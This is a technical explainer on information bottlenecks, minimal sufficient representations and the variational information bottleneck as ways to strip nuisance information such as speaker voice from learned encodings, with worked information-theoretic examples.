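# Information bottlenecks and discrete codebooks as ways to remove nuisance information from learned representations

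## Inputs, nuisances and the limit on what an encoder can pass on

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a recording, into a shorter list of numbers, called its representation. A decoder is a second network that uses the representation to predict something about the input or to rebuild it. A trained encoder often keeps details in the representation that the prediction does not need. An information bottleneck limits how much information the encoder can pass on, and researchers impose one partly in the hope that it will remove these details. Two common forms are the variational information bottleneck, which adds noise to the representation and penalises the information that remains, and vector quantisation, which restricts the encoder to a finite list of codes.

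Suppose the input is a recording of the sentence "Please call Stella" and the task is to transcribe it. *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares two recordings of this sentence, one by a slow speaker with a high, bright voice and one by a fast speaker with a low, deep voice. The recordings differ in rhythm, pitch and timbre (the character of the voice), and a hum in the room would also change the sound, but the transcript stays the same. Let X be the recording, Y the words, Z the representation, and N a nuisance, which is anything that changes the recording but is irrelevant to the task, such as the voice or the hum.

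The words are a very small part of what a speech recording contains. *Auditory information loss in real-world listening environments* (2019) gives a rate of 705,600 bits per second for sound recorded at 44,100 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, while the same speech as compressed text needs about 18. Much of the difference is redundancy that a good audio format can remove, but the largest reduction the paper gives for a negligible loss of fidelity is elevenfold, which still leaves over 60,000 bits per second.

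### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to identify the value of a random variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is more predictable. For speech, *Alternatives to speech in low bit rate communication systems* (2010) estimates 53 bits per second, assuming ten phonemes a second drawn from 40 equally likely ones, each of which carries log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. The true figure is lower because real phonemes are neither equally likely nor independent of their neighbours. In *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, Kamper (2026) trained language models on phonetic transcripts of 960 hours of English audiobooks and measured how many bits they needed to encode speech that was not in the training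 data. The lowest rate was about 28 bits per second, with whole words as the units. This is an upper estimate, since an imperfect model always uses some extra bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Here H(A|B) is the entropy left in A once B is known. Suppose a recording is equally likely to come from either of two speakers, and one binary feature of the representation matches the speaker 90% of the time. The uncertainty about the speaker is 1 bit before the feature is known and 0.47 bits after, so the feature carries 0.53 bits about the speaker. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

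The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same values:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the number of extra bits per symbol a sender needs when using a code designed for q on data that follow p. With p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.53 bits; with the two swapped it is 0.74, so the order matters. The 0.53 matches the earlier figure because mutual information is a divergence averaged over inputs, I(Z;X) = E KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)), and the feature above follows a 90/10 split for each speaker but a 50/50 split over both speakers together. The penalty in the variational information bottleneck is derived from this identity.

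### Sufficient and minimal representations

An encoder may be random, so in general it is a conditional distribution p(z|x). It receives only the recording X, so Z can depend on the words Y only through X. The data processing inequality then gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), which means that encoding can lose information about the words but cannot add any. The same is true of information about the nuisance. It is also true of every later stage, so a decoder that receives only Z cannot recover a voice that the encoder has removed.

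Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give the definitions that most later work uses. A representation Z is sufficient for the task if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that it keeps all the information the input X contains about Y. The input itself is always sufficient, so a representation can be sufficient without removing any nuisance information. A representation is minimal if it has the smallest I(Z;X) of all sufficient representations. It may still have many dimensions, because minimality refers to information rather than size. A representation is invariant to a nuisance N if I(Z;N) = 0.

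This definition of a nuisance is stricter than the everyday one because it requires N to be statistically independent of Y. Real data often violate this requirement. For example, if every speaker in a collection reads a different book, the voice helps predict the words, even though a transcriber should not rely on it.

### The information bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from a gap in the theory of lossy compression. Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest rate (information kept about the input) at which a given distortion (average error) is achievable. Somebody has to choose the error measure first, however, and that choice already settles which features of the signal survive. For speech, nobody knows the right measure. Their solution was to let a second variable define what is relevant. If Y is the transcript, the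 voice is a nuisance; if Y is the speaker's identity, the words are. In the notation used here, the encoder should maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The first term rewards information about the task. The second penalises every bit kept about the input, whatever that bit describes, and β sets the size of the penalty. The 1999 paper puts β on the other term and minimises I(Z;X) − βI(Z;Y), so its β is the reciprocal of the one used here, and a large value means weak compression. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's 2020 tutorial, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, uses both conventions. It also traces the optimisation problem to 1975 work by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who needed it for a different purpose.

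A toy example illustrates the two terms. Let Y be one of two sentences and N one of two speakers, each chosen by an independent fair coin flip, and let the recording X be the pair (Y, N). All values are in bits.

| What Z contains | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | I(Z;N) | Objective at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and speaker | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Sentence only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Speaker only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
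| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any β between 0 and 1, the code that holds only the sentence scores best. At β = 0 it ties with the code that holds everything, and above 1 the best code is empty. The codes in the two middle rows each carry one bit about the input, so a cap of one bit on I(Z;X) admits either. Only the term with Y separates the useful code from the useless one. For β between 0 and 1, the best code contains nothing about the speaker, which is a special case of a theorem by Achille and Soatto. Real data may not meet the theorem's conditions.

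Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder. In the convention used here it is

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−KL[p(y|x)‖p(y|z)] / β)

An input x is likely to receive the code z when the two lead to similar predictions about Y. Two recordings that lead to the same predictions about the words therefore have the same probability of receiving each code, however different they sound. The divergence between predictions serves as the error measure, so nobody has to specify one separately. The formula defines p(y|z) in terms of the encoder, so one has to solve it by repeated substitution, which requires finite sets of values and a known joint distribution of X and Y. Photographs and audio meet neither requirement, so neural versions of the method use bounds instead.

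### Why a narrow layer is not a strict limit

Giving an encoder few output numbers restricts it much less than it seems to, because one number can hold several measurements. For example, a single linear unit can combine the two-decimal measurements a = 0.37 and b = 0.82 into z = a + b/100 = 0.3782. A decoder that can read fine digits can then recover both.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that if the input has a continuous distribution and the network is deterministic, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights, at any layer and any width. The theorem covers leaky ReLU and common smooth activation functions such as tanh. Plain ReLU units can make the information finite because they output exactly zero over a whole range of inputs.

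With a finite data set, the mutual information between input and layer is finite but no more useful. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined a small tanh network whose hidden layers shrink from ten units to three, with 4,096 equally likely inputs. The true mutual information is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training, even at the layer with three units, because different inputs almost surely produce different outputs. Earlier work had reported that this information falls as the network learns, but it had sorted the outputs into bins before measuring, and the reported fall reflected outputs moving closer together.

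Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different final vectors, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. They also recovered exact prompts from the hidden states at all positions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) therefore treats inversion as a problem with a single correct answer, where the only difficulty is computing it efficiently.

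Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a real vector cannot hold infinite information, but its capacity is still very large. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, point out that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits can hold 32,768 bits, or about 1,900 tokens (words or pieces of words). To test how much of this capacity a model can use, they froze a language model and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a given text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, at 99% accuracy per token. However, they optimised each vector separately for its text, and a trained encoder can usually compress only about ten tokens into a vector without loss.

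This gap between capacity and use is presumably why narrow layers do work in practice. AutoVC, a voice-conversion system that Qian and colleagues built on, removes timbre using only a narrow layer and a decoder that receives the speaker's identity separately. But the layer has to be the right width, and there is no formula for calculating it. *SpeechSplit 2.0* (2022) describes how its predecessor's designers had to tune the width of the rhythm encoder, and then that of the content encoder, so that each would hold only one component of speech.

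A strict limit requires destroying fine distinctions, which can be done to the number 0.3782 in two ways. Adding random noise of about 0.01 removes b and only slightly blurs a. Rounding to two decimals, so that z can take only about a hundred values, removes b completely. In both cases b is lost because the encoder happened to put it in the small digits. If the encoder had computed b + a/100, the same noise would have removed a instead.

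With noise, the information is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that a reader of Z can still tell apart, as Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain. Their smallest example is a single tanh unit with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and four inputs, three from one class and one from the other. If the four outputs lie well apart and the inputs are equally common, the noisy output carries 2 bits. If training pulls the three outputs of the same class together until the noise hides the gaps between them, about 0.8 bits remain. This example relies on tanh keeping the outputs between −1 and 1. An unbounded unit with signal variance P and noise variance σ² can pass at most ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits, which is 2 bits when P is 15 times σ², but an encoder can raise this to 5.3 bits by multiplying its outputs by ten. Noise therefore limits information only if the scale of the outputs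 is also bounded or large outputs are penalized, as they are in the variational information bottleneck.

With a finite set of K codes, the limit is simpler. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) states it in one line: I(Z;X) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ K. One choice from 512 codes therefore carries at most 9 bits, whatever the encoder does. Training is harder, however. Amjad and Geiger note that discrete representations make the objective piecewise constant. A small change in the weights usually changes no code, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Vector quantisation has to work around this. The limit can also be much higher than necessary. An encoder that emits fifty such codes a second can pass on up to 450 bits per second, while Kamper estimates that conveying the words takes about 28.

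### Removing, disentangling and ignoring a nuisance

A nuisance N is removed when the representation Z carries no information about it, meaning I(Z;N) = 0. If N is the speaker's identity, anyone who obtains Z learns nothing from it about who is speaking, whatever decoder they build.

Disentangling keeps the nuisance information but stores it separately. SpeechSplit, the system of Qian and colleagues, has separate encoders for content, rhythm and pitch, and uses a speaker label for timbre. A user can swap the pitch of one recording for that of another without changing the words, which would be impossible if the pitch had been removed. Only the content code is supposed to be free of nuisance information, and whether it is depends on what counts as content. Qian and colleagues define content to include whatever is not rhythm, pitch or timbre, so a hum in the room would belong to the content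 code. Achille and Soatto use "disentangled" more narrowly, for a representation whose components are statistically independent of one another.

A decoder can ignore nuisance information that is still present in the representation. A classifier may give the same transcript for both speakers even though they can be identified perfectly from the layer it reads. Amjad and Geiger point out that a layer in a good classifier has a high I(Z;Y) but need not have a small I(Z;X). Good accuracy across voices is therefore no evidence that speaker information has been removed from the representation, and a new decoder trained on the same representation may use speaker information that the old one ignored.

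In the toy case, the code (sentence, speaker) is disentangled, and a decoder that reads only the first entry is unaffected by the speaker. Replacing that entry with a bit that is 1 when the sentence and speaker numbers match loses no information, since a decoder can work out the sentence from the two entries together. But the code is no longer disentangled, because the sentence no longer has its own entry. The information bottleneck objective gives both codes the same score, because mutual information does not change under reversible recoding. The objective can give a code that removes information a better score than one that keeps it, but it cannot separate disentangled from entangled codes that keep the same information.

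## Why a minimal sufficient representation would contain no nuisance

In the example with two sentences and two speakers, the best code under the information bottleneck objective contained no information about the speaker, although the speaker does not appear in the objective. Achille and Soatto proved that this is true far more generally. A code that must keep all the information about the label, and as little else as possible, leaves out anything independent of the label.

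### The bound and its proof

The theorem has two premises. The nuisance N is independent of the task variable Y, and the representation Z depends on Y and N only through the input X, as it does for any encoder that receives nothing but X. Then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y)

The right-hand side is the code's information about the input minus its information about the label. We call this difference the excess. The proof has three steps.

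1. Y and N affect Z only through X, so by the data processing inequality I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. The chain rule splits the left side into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N), where the last term is what Z adds about the label for somebody who already knows the nuisance.
3. That last term is at least I(Z;Y). Knowing N leaves the uncertainty about Y at H(Y), because the two are independent, and once Z is known N can only reduce the uncertainty further. So H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

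Together these give I(Z;X) ≥ I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y), which is the bound.

Achille and Soatto state the result for sufficient representations, where I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y), which is fixed by the data. The encoder can then change only I(Z;X), and lowering it lowers the upper bound on how much information Z can carry about any nuisance. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to list or label the nuisances. The bound also suggests why depth might help. Each layer of a plain network takes input only from the layer before it, so I(Z;X) cannot increase from layer to layer, and if the last layer is still sufficient, it has the lowest bound.

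### A three-bit example

Let X consist of a label bit Y and two nuisance bits N₁ and N₂, all independent fair coin flips. Let N be the pair (N₁, N₂). All values are in bits.

| What Z contains | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | Bound on I(Z;N) | I(Z;N) | I(Z;N₁) | I(Z;N₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of X | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y and N₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y, and whether N₁ = N₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
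| Y only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the input allows up to 3 − 1 = 2 bits of nuisance information, and the copy contains both. The one-bit code allows 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the third row, the code holds one bit about the pair of nuisances but nothing about either one alone, so testing them one at a time would miss it.

### When the bound is tight

With only an upper bound, a code with a large excess could still be harmless. Achille and Soatto rule this out by constructing a nuisance that accounts for the excess. They show that for any input X and any discrete label Y, there is a nuisance N, independent of Y, such that X is a function of Y and N. If loudness were the only feature of a recording and Y were the sentence spoken, N could be the recording's loudness percentile among recordings of the same sentence. Percentiles are spread evenly for every sentence, so N carries no information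 about which sentence was spoken, but the sentence and percentile together determine the loudness.

For this nuisance the first step of the proof becomes an equality, and a sufficient code satisfies

I(Z;N) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) − ε, with 0 ≤ ε ≤ H(Y|X)

If the input determines the label, ε is zero and every excess bit is about N. A sufficient code is then free of all nuisances exactly when it is minimal. But the constructed N combines everything that varies within a class. Two excess bits might describe the hum in the room and nothing about the voice, so the converse does not show that a code carries information about any particular nuisance.

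Achille and Soatto treat ε as generally negligible because inputs usually determine their labels almost completely. Li and El Gamal (2017) proved a result about the same construction in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*. It implies that, even when inputs leave their labels uncertain, one can choose N so that ε is at most log₂(I(X;Y) + 1) + 4 bits. This bound does not help with ten classes, because H(Y|X) is already at most about 3.3 bits. For a transcript that shares 100 bits with the recording, it limits ε to about 10.7 bits, however ambiguous the recording is.

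In *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026) worked out when a nuisance can account for everything about the input that the label leaves undetermined. If such a nuisance exists, ε is zero for every sufficient code. One always exists when the input determines the label. Otherwise, one can exist only if every input that two labels can both produce has the same probability under each.

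A one-bit input that matches a fair binary label 90% of the time fails this condition. Its two values lead to different predictions, so a sufficient code has to keep the whole bit, although I(X;Y) is only 0.53 bits. No encoder can remove the other 0.47 bits and keep the code sufficient. By the formula of Coban and colleagues for binary labels, the most informative nuisance accounts for 0.2 bits of this excess. This nuisance is a three-way switch that makes the input copy the label with probability 0.8, sets it to 0 with probability 0.1, and sets it to 1 with probability 0.1. The input reveals a little about the switch's position, so a minimal sufficient code can still contain some nuisance information when labels are ambiguous. Achille and Soatto use the weaker term "maximally insensitive" for such a code, meaning that no other sufficient code contains less nuisance information.

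### How much a larger code permits

Suppose a code for ten equally common classes contains all 3.3 bits of information about the label and 20 bits in total. By the bound, at most 20 − 3.3 = 16.7 of those bits can be about nuisance, enough to identify one speaker among about 105,000. If the input determines the label, the nuisance constructed in the converse accounts for all 16.7 bits.

The bound is weakest for simple nuisances. A binary nuisance, such as which of two microphones made the recording, carries at most one bit, so the bound doesn't limit its leakage until the code is smaller than 4.3 bits. At 3.5 bits the ceiling is 0.2 bits, and someone could still guess the microphone correctly from the code up to 76% of the time. The bound therefore guarantees protection against a one-bit nuisance only if the code is within a fraction of a bit of the minimum, not just much smaller than the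 input.

### Testing the premises

The third step of the proof needs Y and N to be independent. Achille and Soatto reject as too weak the alternative condition I(Y;N|X) = 0, which requires only that N add nothing about the label once the input is known. If the input determines the label, every variable meets that condition, including the label itself, so everything would count as a nuisance. A later section covers nuisances that do predict the label.

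The bound written with I(Z;Y) holds for any representation Z, but the version with I(X;Y) requires Z to be sufficient. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, call the label information that a representation loses its sufficiency deficit, I(X;Y|Z). The nuisance information in Z is at most I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) plus this deficit. For the earlier code that holds only the speaker, I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) is zero, and the deficit of one bit accounts for the nuisance. Likewise, a ten-class code of 3.3 bits that holds only 3.0 bits about the label can hold up to 0.3 bits of nuisance.

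In theory, maximizing I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X) gives a minimal sufficient code, a result Achille and Soatto derive in the limit as β approaches 0. If the input determines the label, any β between 0 and 1 works. In that case, I(Z;X) is at least I(Z;Y), so the objective is at most (1 − β)H(Y), and only a minimal sufficient code attains that bound. However, Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018) showed in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that varying β in such problems does not produce the intermediate trade-offs between compression and prediction. The optimum jumps from the whole label to an empty code at β = 1, as in the two-speaker example.

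The minimal sufficient code can also be hard to represent. The posterior, the list of probabilities of each label given the input, is always such a code, and for ten classes it has only nine free numbers. But Achille and Soatto (2017) note in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* that in general no finite-dimensional representation is both minimal and sufficient, so a network can only approximate one.

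Training introduces further errors. Neural networks are trained to minimise an approximation to the objective, which the next section explains, and Tavakoli and Bose show that the two match only if the decoder and the assumed distribution of codes are both exact. They tested eight compression levels on four image datasets, using either a network trained from scratch for each level or a fixed feature extractor followed by a small compressor for each level. The networks trained from scratch averaged 57.3% accuracy, and the fixed extractor averaged 65.6%. Most of the gap came from strong compression, where the networks trained from scratch collapsed. Training from scratch evidently missed better encoders at those settings.

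Without any information penalty, there is even less reason to expect a minimal code. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives excess parameters and missing regularisation as reasons a network may not learn one. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) looked for minimal codes in small networks that estimate a hidden stimulus from 100 simulated neurons. The neurons' overall activity level varies as a nuisance. They trained probes, which are separate models that recover a quantity from a frozen representation. The probes recovered the correct posterior fairly well from the hidden layer. They also recovered the raw inputs about as well from this layer as from a control network that copies its inputs.

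These networks had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, so nothing forced them to compress. But Kalburge and Lengyel also trained recurrent networks to track a moving value through 40 noisy observations, first with 13 hidden units and then with 5. These networks discarded some of the older observations, though far less than the optimal method would, and they represented the posterior worse than the controls did. Ordinary training therefore produced good estimates without minimal codes. Kalburge and Lengyel did not test training with an explicit penalty.

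The theorem applies to the distribution that produces the data, and a training set is only a sample from it. Suppose every training recording has its own background hum. The hum is independent of the label across all possible recordings, but within the training set it identifies the recording and therefore the label. An encoder could memorise which hum goes with which label. Its code would then hold 3.3 bits about the training inputs, all about the label, and would count as minimal and sufficient on the training set, but on new recordings it would hold only nuisance. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) accordingly treats the bottleneck on a network's activations (the outputs of its layers) as degenerate when computed on the training set, and concludes that it cannot enforce any desirable property there.

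Wrong labels cause a related problem, and *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) proves the inequality again as part of a method for handling them. If a tenth of the recorded labels in a balanced two-class problem are wrong at random, a one-bit code that reproduces the recorded labels contains only 0.53 bits of information about the true ones. The other 0.47 bits are excess with respect to the true label, even though the code is minimal for the label it was trained on.

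### Information in the weights

Achille and Soatto address the problem of the finite sample by limiting a different quantity, the information I(w;D) that the trained weights w contain about the training set D, with both treated as random. A network that memorises labels needs more of this information with every example, while one that learns a general rule needs only a bounded amount, however many examples there are. They therefore add βI(w;D) to the usual prediction loss.

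To test this, they trained networks on small photographs with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. Theory predicts that networks will memorise the labels when β is below 1 but not when it is above 1, and several architectures did switch from fitting all the labels to fitting none near that value. Fitting fully random labels took about 3 nats more information per image than fitting the real ones, roughly in line with the 2.3 nats in a ten-class label.

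This concerns what the network stores about old inputs, whereas invariance concerns what Z holds about a new one. Noise provides the connection. Achille and Soatto multiply each weight by a random factor whose logarithm has variance α, and a larger α means less information in the weights. For a single linear layer with uncorrelated inputs and some technical conditions, they prove that

g(α) ≤ [I(Z;X) + TC(Z)] / dim(Z) ≤ g(α) + c, where g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α))

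Here TC(Z), the total correlation, measures how far the components of Z are from being independent of one another, dim(Z) is the number of units, and c is small when the input has many dimensions. The value of g is 2.3 nats per unit when α = 0.01, which varies each weight by about 10%, and 0.23 when α = 1, where the standard deviation of the factor exceeds its mean. Less information in the weights means a smaller sum of I(Z;X) and total correlation. If Z stays sufficient, the nuisance theorem implies that a smaller I(Z;X) lowers the upper bound on nuisance information in Z. The paper's measurements on partly covered digits, described in a later section, are consistent with this.

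The result suggests how to reduce nuisance information but guarantees little about how much remains. A layer of 200 units at α = 1 still has a sum of at least 46 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for a ten-class label. For several layers, the result gives only an upper limit, which can be loose because nobody knows how much of the input actually passes through each layer.

A deployed network also usually has fixed weights, so there is no noise to limit the information its activations carry about the input. Achille, Paolini and Soatto therefore introduced "effective information", the information about the input that would remain in the activations if the weights were disturbed to a degree that the task tolerates. They show that networks with less information in their weights have less effective information, and conclude that such networks are effectively invariant to nuisances. In the terms of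 the previous section, such a network ignores the nuisance but may not have removed it. Achille and colleagues note that a classifier's final activations can retain enough information to reconstruct the image, and that nothing forces training to destroy it.

### When nuisance and label depend on each other

Part of the theorem holds even if N and Y are not independent. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) uses a stricter definition of minimality, I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y), under which all the code's information about the input is information about the label. It proves that such a code satisfies I(Z;N|Y) = 0. The proof is the earlier one without its third step. The chain rule gives I(Z;N|Y) = I(Z;Y,N) − I(Z;Y), and the data processing inequality bounds this above by I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), which is zero.

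Once the label is known, then, the code contains no further information about the nuisance, though it may contain a good deal when the label is unknown. If each of two speakers reads their own sentence 90% of the time, a code that holds only the sentence carries 0.53 bits about the speaker. No encoder can avoid this while keeping the sentence, because anyone who knows the sentence can use it to guess the speaker. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a banana, where a code for the shape also suggests the colour yellow.

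Some inputs have no code that is both strictly minimal and sufficient, such as the one-bit input that matches its label 90% of the time. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also measure the degree of minimality as the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(Z;X), which is 1 for a strictly minimal code and 0.17 for the ten-class code of 20 bits. When they added nuisance noise to artificial codes, this ratio was the only one of the measures they compared that changed. To compute it, they sort each component of Z into bins, usually 20, so the ratio depends on the bin width, and nuisance information in digits finer than the bins would not lower it.

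## The variational information bottleneck: noise and a penalty on information

Training an encoder on the objective I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;X) requires the gradients of both terms, but nobody can calculate either term exactly for a neural network on real data. The first depends on p(y|z), the distribution of labels among inputs that could have produced the code z. The second depends on p(z), the distribution of codes over all inputs. Both require a sum over every possible input, such as every possible photograph or recording. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which replaces each unknown distribution with an approximation whose error always goes in a known direction. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, two other groups published closely related methods at about the same time.

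### From the objective to a loss

The label term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and the data fix H(Y). Let q(y|z) be the decoder, a network that gives each label a probability after reading z. Its average prediction loss, −log q(y|z), equals H(Y|Z) plus the average divergence KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)). A divergence is never negative, so

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

Ordinary classifier training raises the right-hand side. The gap between the two sides is the decoder's error, which is zero if the decoder outputs the true probabilities.

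For the other term, recall that I(Z;X) = E KL(p(z|x)‖p(z)). Alemi and colleagues put a reference distribution r(z), which the designer chooses, in place of p(z):

I(Z;X) ≤ E KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))

*Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the right-hand side exceeds the left by exactly KL(p(z)‖r(z)). The penalty is therefore the information plus this difference, which measures how far the distribution of codes over all inputs is from the reference distribution.

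Putting the two bounds together gives the VIB loss for one training example, averaged over the encoder's noise:

−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))

Lowering the average of this loss raises a lower bound on the original objective. The loss does not refer to the nuisance. Alemi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, the variational fair autoencoder, whose user has to specify which aspects of the input to ignore. If the decoder rebuilds the input instead of predicting a label, and β is 1, the same formula is the loss of the variational autoencoder, a widely used generative model.

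### A Gaussian encoder

Alemi and colleagues used an encoder that outputs two numbers for each component of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and then draws z from the normal distribution they describe. A random draw has no obvious derivative with respect to μ and σ, which would stop training. The reparameterisation trick is to draw standard normal noise ε separately and compute

z = μ + σε

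Now z changes by 1 for each unit of μ and by ε for each unit of σ, so gradients reach the encoder's weights. One draw of ε per example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

The reference distribution is a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the penalty for one component then has a simple formula:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

If the encoder gives a component mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 for an input, the penalty is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32 nats, or 3.3 bits. Two nats come from the mean's distance from zero and 0.32 from the standard deviation being below 1. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a component with these values for every input carries no information.

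The mean term penalizes an encoder for scaling up its outputs to overcome fixed noise, the loophole described earlier. A mean of 20 would add 200 nats to the penalty. The encoder could shrink the noise instead, but once σ is small, each further halving adds almost exactly one bit.

### How a larger β hides detail

The noise level comes from a balance between the two parts of the loss. Suppose noise in one component raises the prediction loss by ½cσ², where c measures how sensitive the decoder is to that component. Adding β times the penalty and setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

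σ² = β / (β + c)

Suppose c = 1 and the encoder gives two recordings of the same sentence means of 2.0 and 2.3, and a recording of a different sentence a mean of −2. With these means fixed, the table shows how often an ideal observer would correctly guess which of two recordings produced a single noisy z, where chance is 50%.

| β | σ | Same sentence, correct guesses | Different sentences (means 2 and −2), correct guesses | Penalty at mean 2 |
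|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 7.1 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 93% | over 99.99% | 5.5 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 69% | over 99.99% | 4.0 bits |
| 1 | 0.71 | 58% | 99.8% | 3.0 bits |

As β rises, the distributions for the two recordings of the same sentence overlap long before those for the two different sentences do. In real training the means also move, because the penalty pulls them towards zero. If the encoder puts the voice in a separate component that the decoder does not use, then c = 0, and any positive β pushes that component to σ = 1 and μ = 0, which erases the voice information.

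Alemi and colleagues plotted this effect for a code with two components, using an ellipse to show the noise around the code for each of 1,000 test images of handwritten digits. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At β = 0.1, the ellipses for images of the same digit overlapped so much that it was hard to tell from z which image it came from, yet the classifier still worked well. Above a critical value of β, the classes merged too.

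This protection applies only to a single noisy draw. At β = 0.1 in the table, an observer who could average 12 draws for the same recording would identify it 96% of the time. The encoder's mean has no noise, a problem covered in a later section.

### The MNIST experiment

The main test in the 2016 paper used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a code of 256 components, and the decoder was a single linear layer followed by a softmax. With β = 0.001, VIB misclassified 1.13% of the test images, against 1.38% for an ordinary network without regularisation, a difference of 25 mistakes on 10,000 images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave 1.34%. The best competing result, 1.17%, came from a method in an earlier paper that penalised overconfident predictions. Alemi and colleagues did not present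 their figure as state of the art even then, and it is now of historical interest.

With very small β, the network shrank its noise almost to zero and overfitted. When β rose above about 0.01, the error increased sharply. Alemi and colleagues explain that the code then held less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too little to distinguish ten classes. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the penalty was between 10 and 100 bits.

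The pattern was similar on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, using features from an already trained network. The best setting, β = 0.01, gave 80.12% accuracy with a penalty of about 45 bits. Without the penalty, the same architecture used over 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%. Even 45 bits is more than the label requires, since identifying one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits.

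### Why the penalty stayed above 3.3 bits

By the invariance theorem, a ten-class code with 10 bits of information about the input could hold up to 6.7 bits about nuisances, and one with 100 bits could hold nearly 97. However, Alemi and colleagues reported the penalty, which is only an upper bound on this information, so some of the apparent nuisance information may instead be mismatch between the code's actual distribution and the one used to compute the penalty.

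Suppose two sentences are equally common, and the encoder gives every recording of one a mean of 2 and every recording of the other a mean of −2, with σ = 0.5. The code then identifies the sentence and nothing else, so it carries 1 bit, but the penalty is 3.3 bits. The other 2.3 bits arise because the distribution of codes has two separate peaks, unlike the standard normal. If the encoder moves the means to 1 and −1 and lowers σ to 0.3, the penalty falls to 1.8 bits while the information stays at about 1 bit. The penalty can therefore fall because the encoder has rearranged its codes, without removing any information.

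But the mismatch does not have to be large. An encoder could place ten classes at evenly spaced points along one component, six noise standard deviations apart, and scale them so that the codes have mean 0 and variance 1 overall. The penalty would then be 4.1 bits, of which 3.3 are information about the label, so the standard normal reference does not force a penalty of 10 bits or more. The trained networks either used an arrangement with a much larger mismatch or kept real detail about the images, and we cannot tell which from the published totals. Reducing the penalty would also have lowered the loss very little, because at β = 0.001 a penalty of 100 bits adds only 0.07 nats.

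The same example casts doubt on the threshold of 0.01. An empty code has a loss of ln 10 = 2.3 nats. With β = 0.01, the ten-point code has a loss of about 0.04 nats if the encoder sorts the training images correctly. The linear decoder can read this code with no errors except those caused by the noise. The empty code's loss is therefore far above the minimum, and the collapse was probably a failure of training. Alemi and colleagues' two-component network still classified well at β = 0.1.

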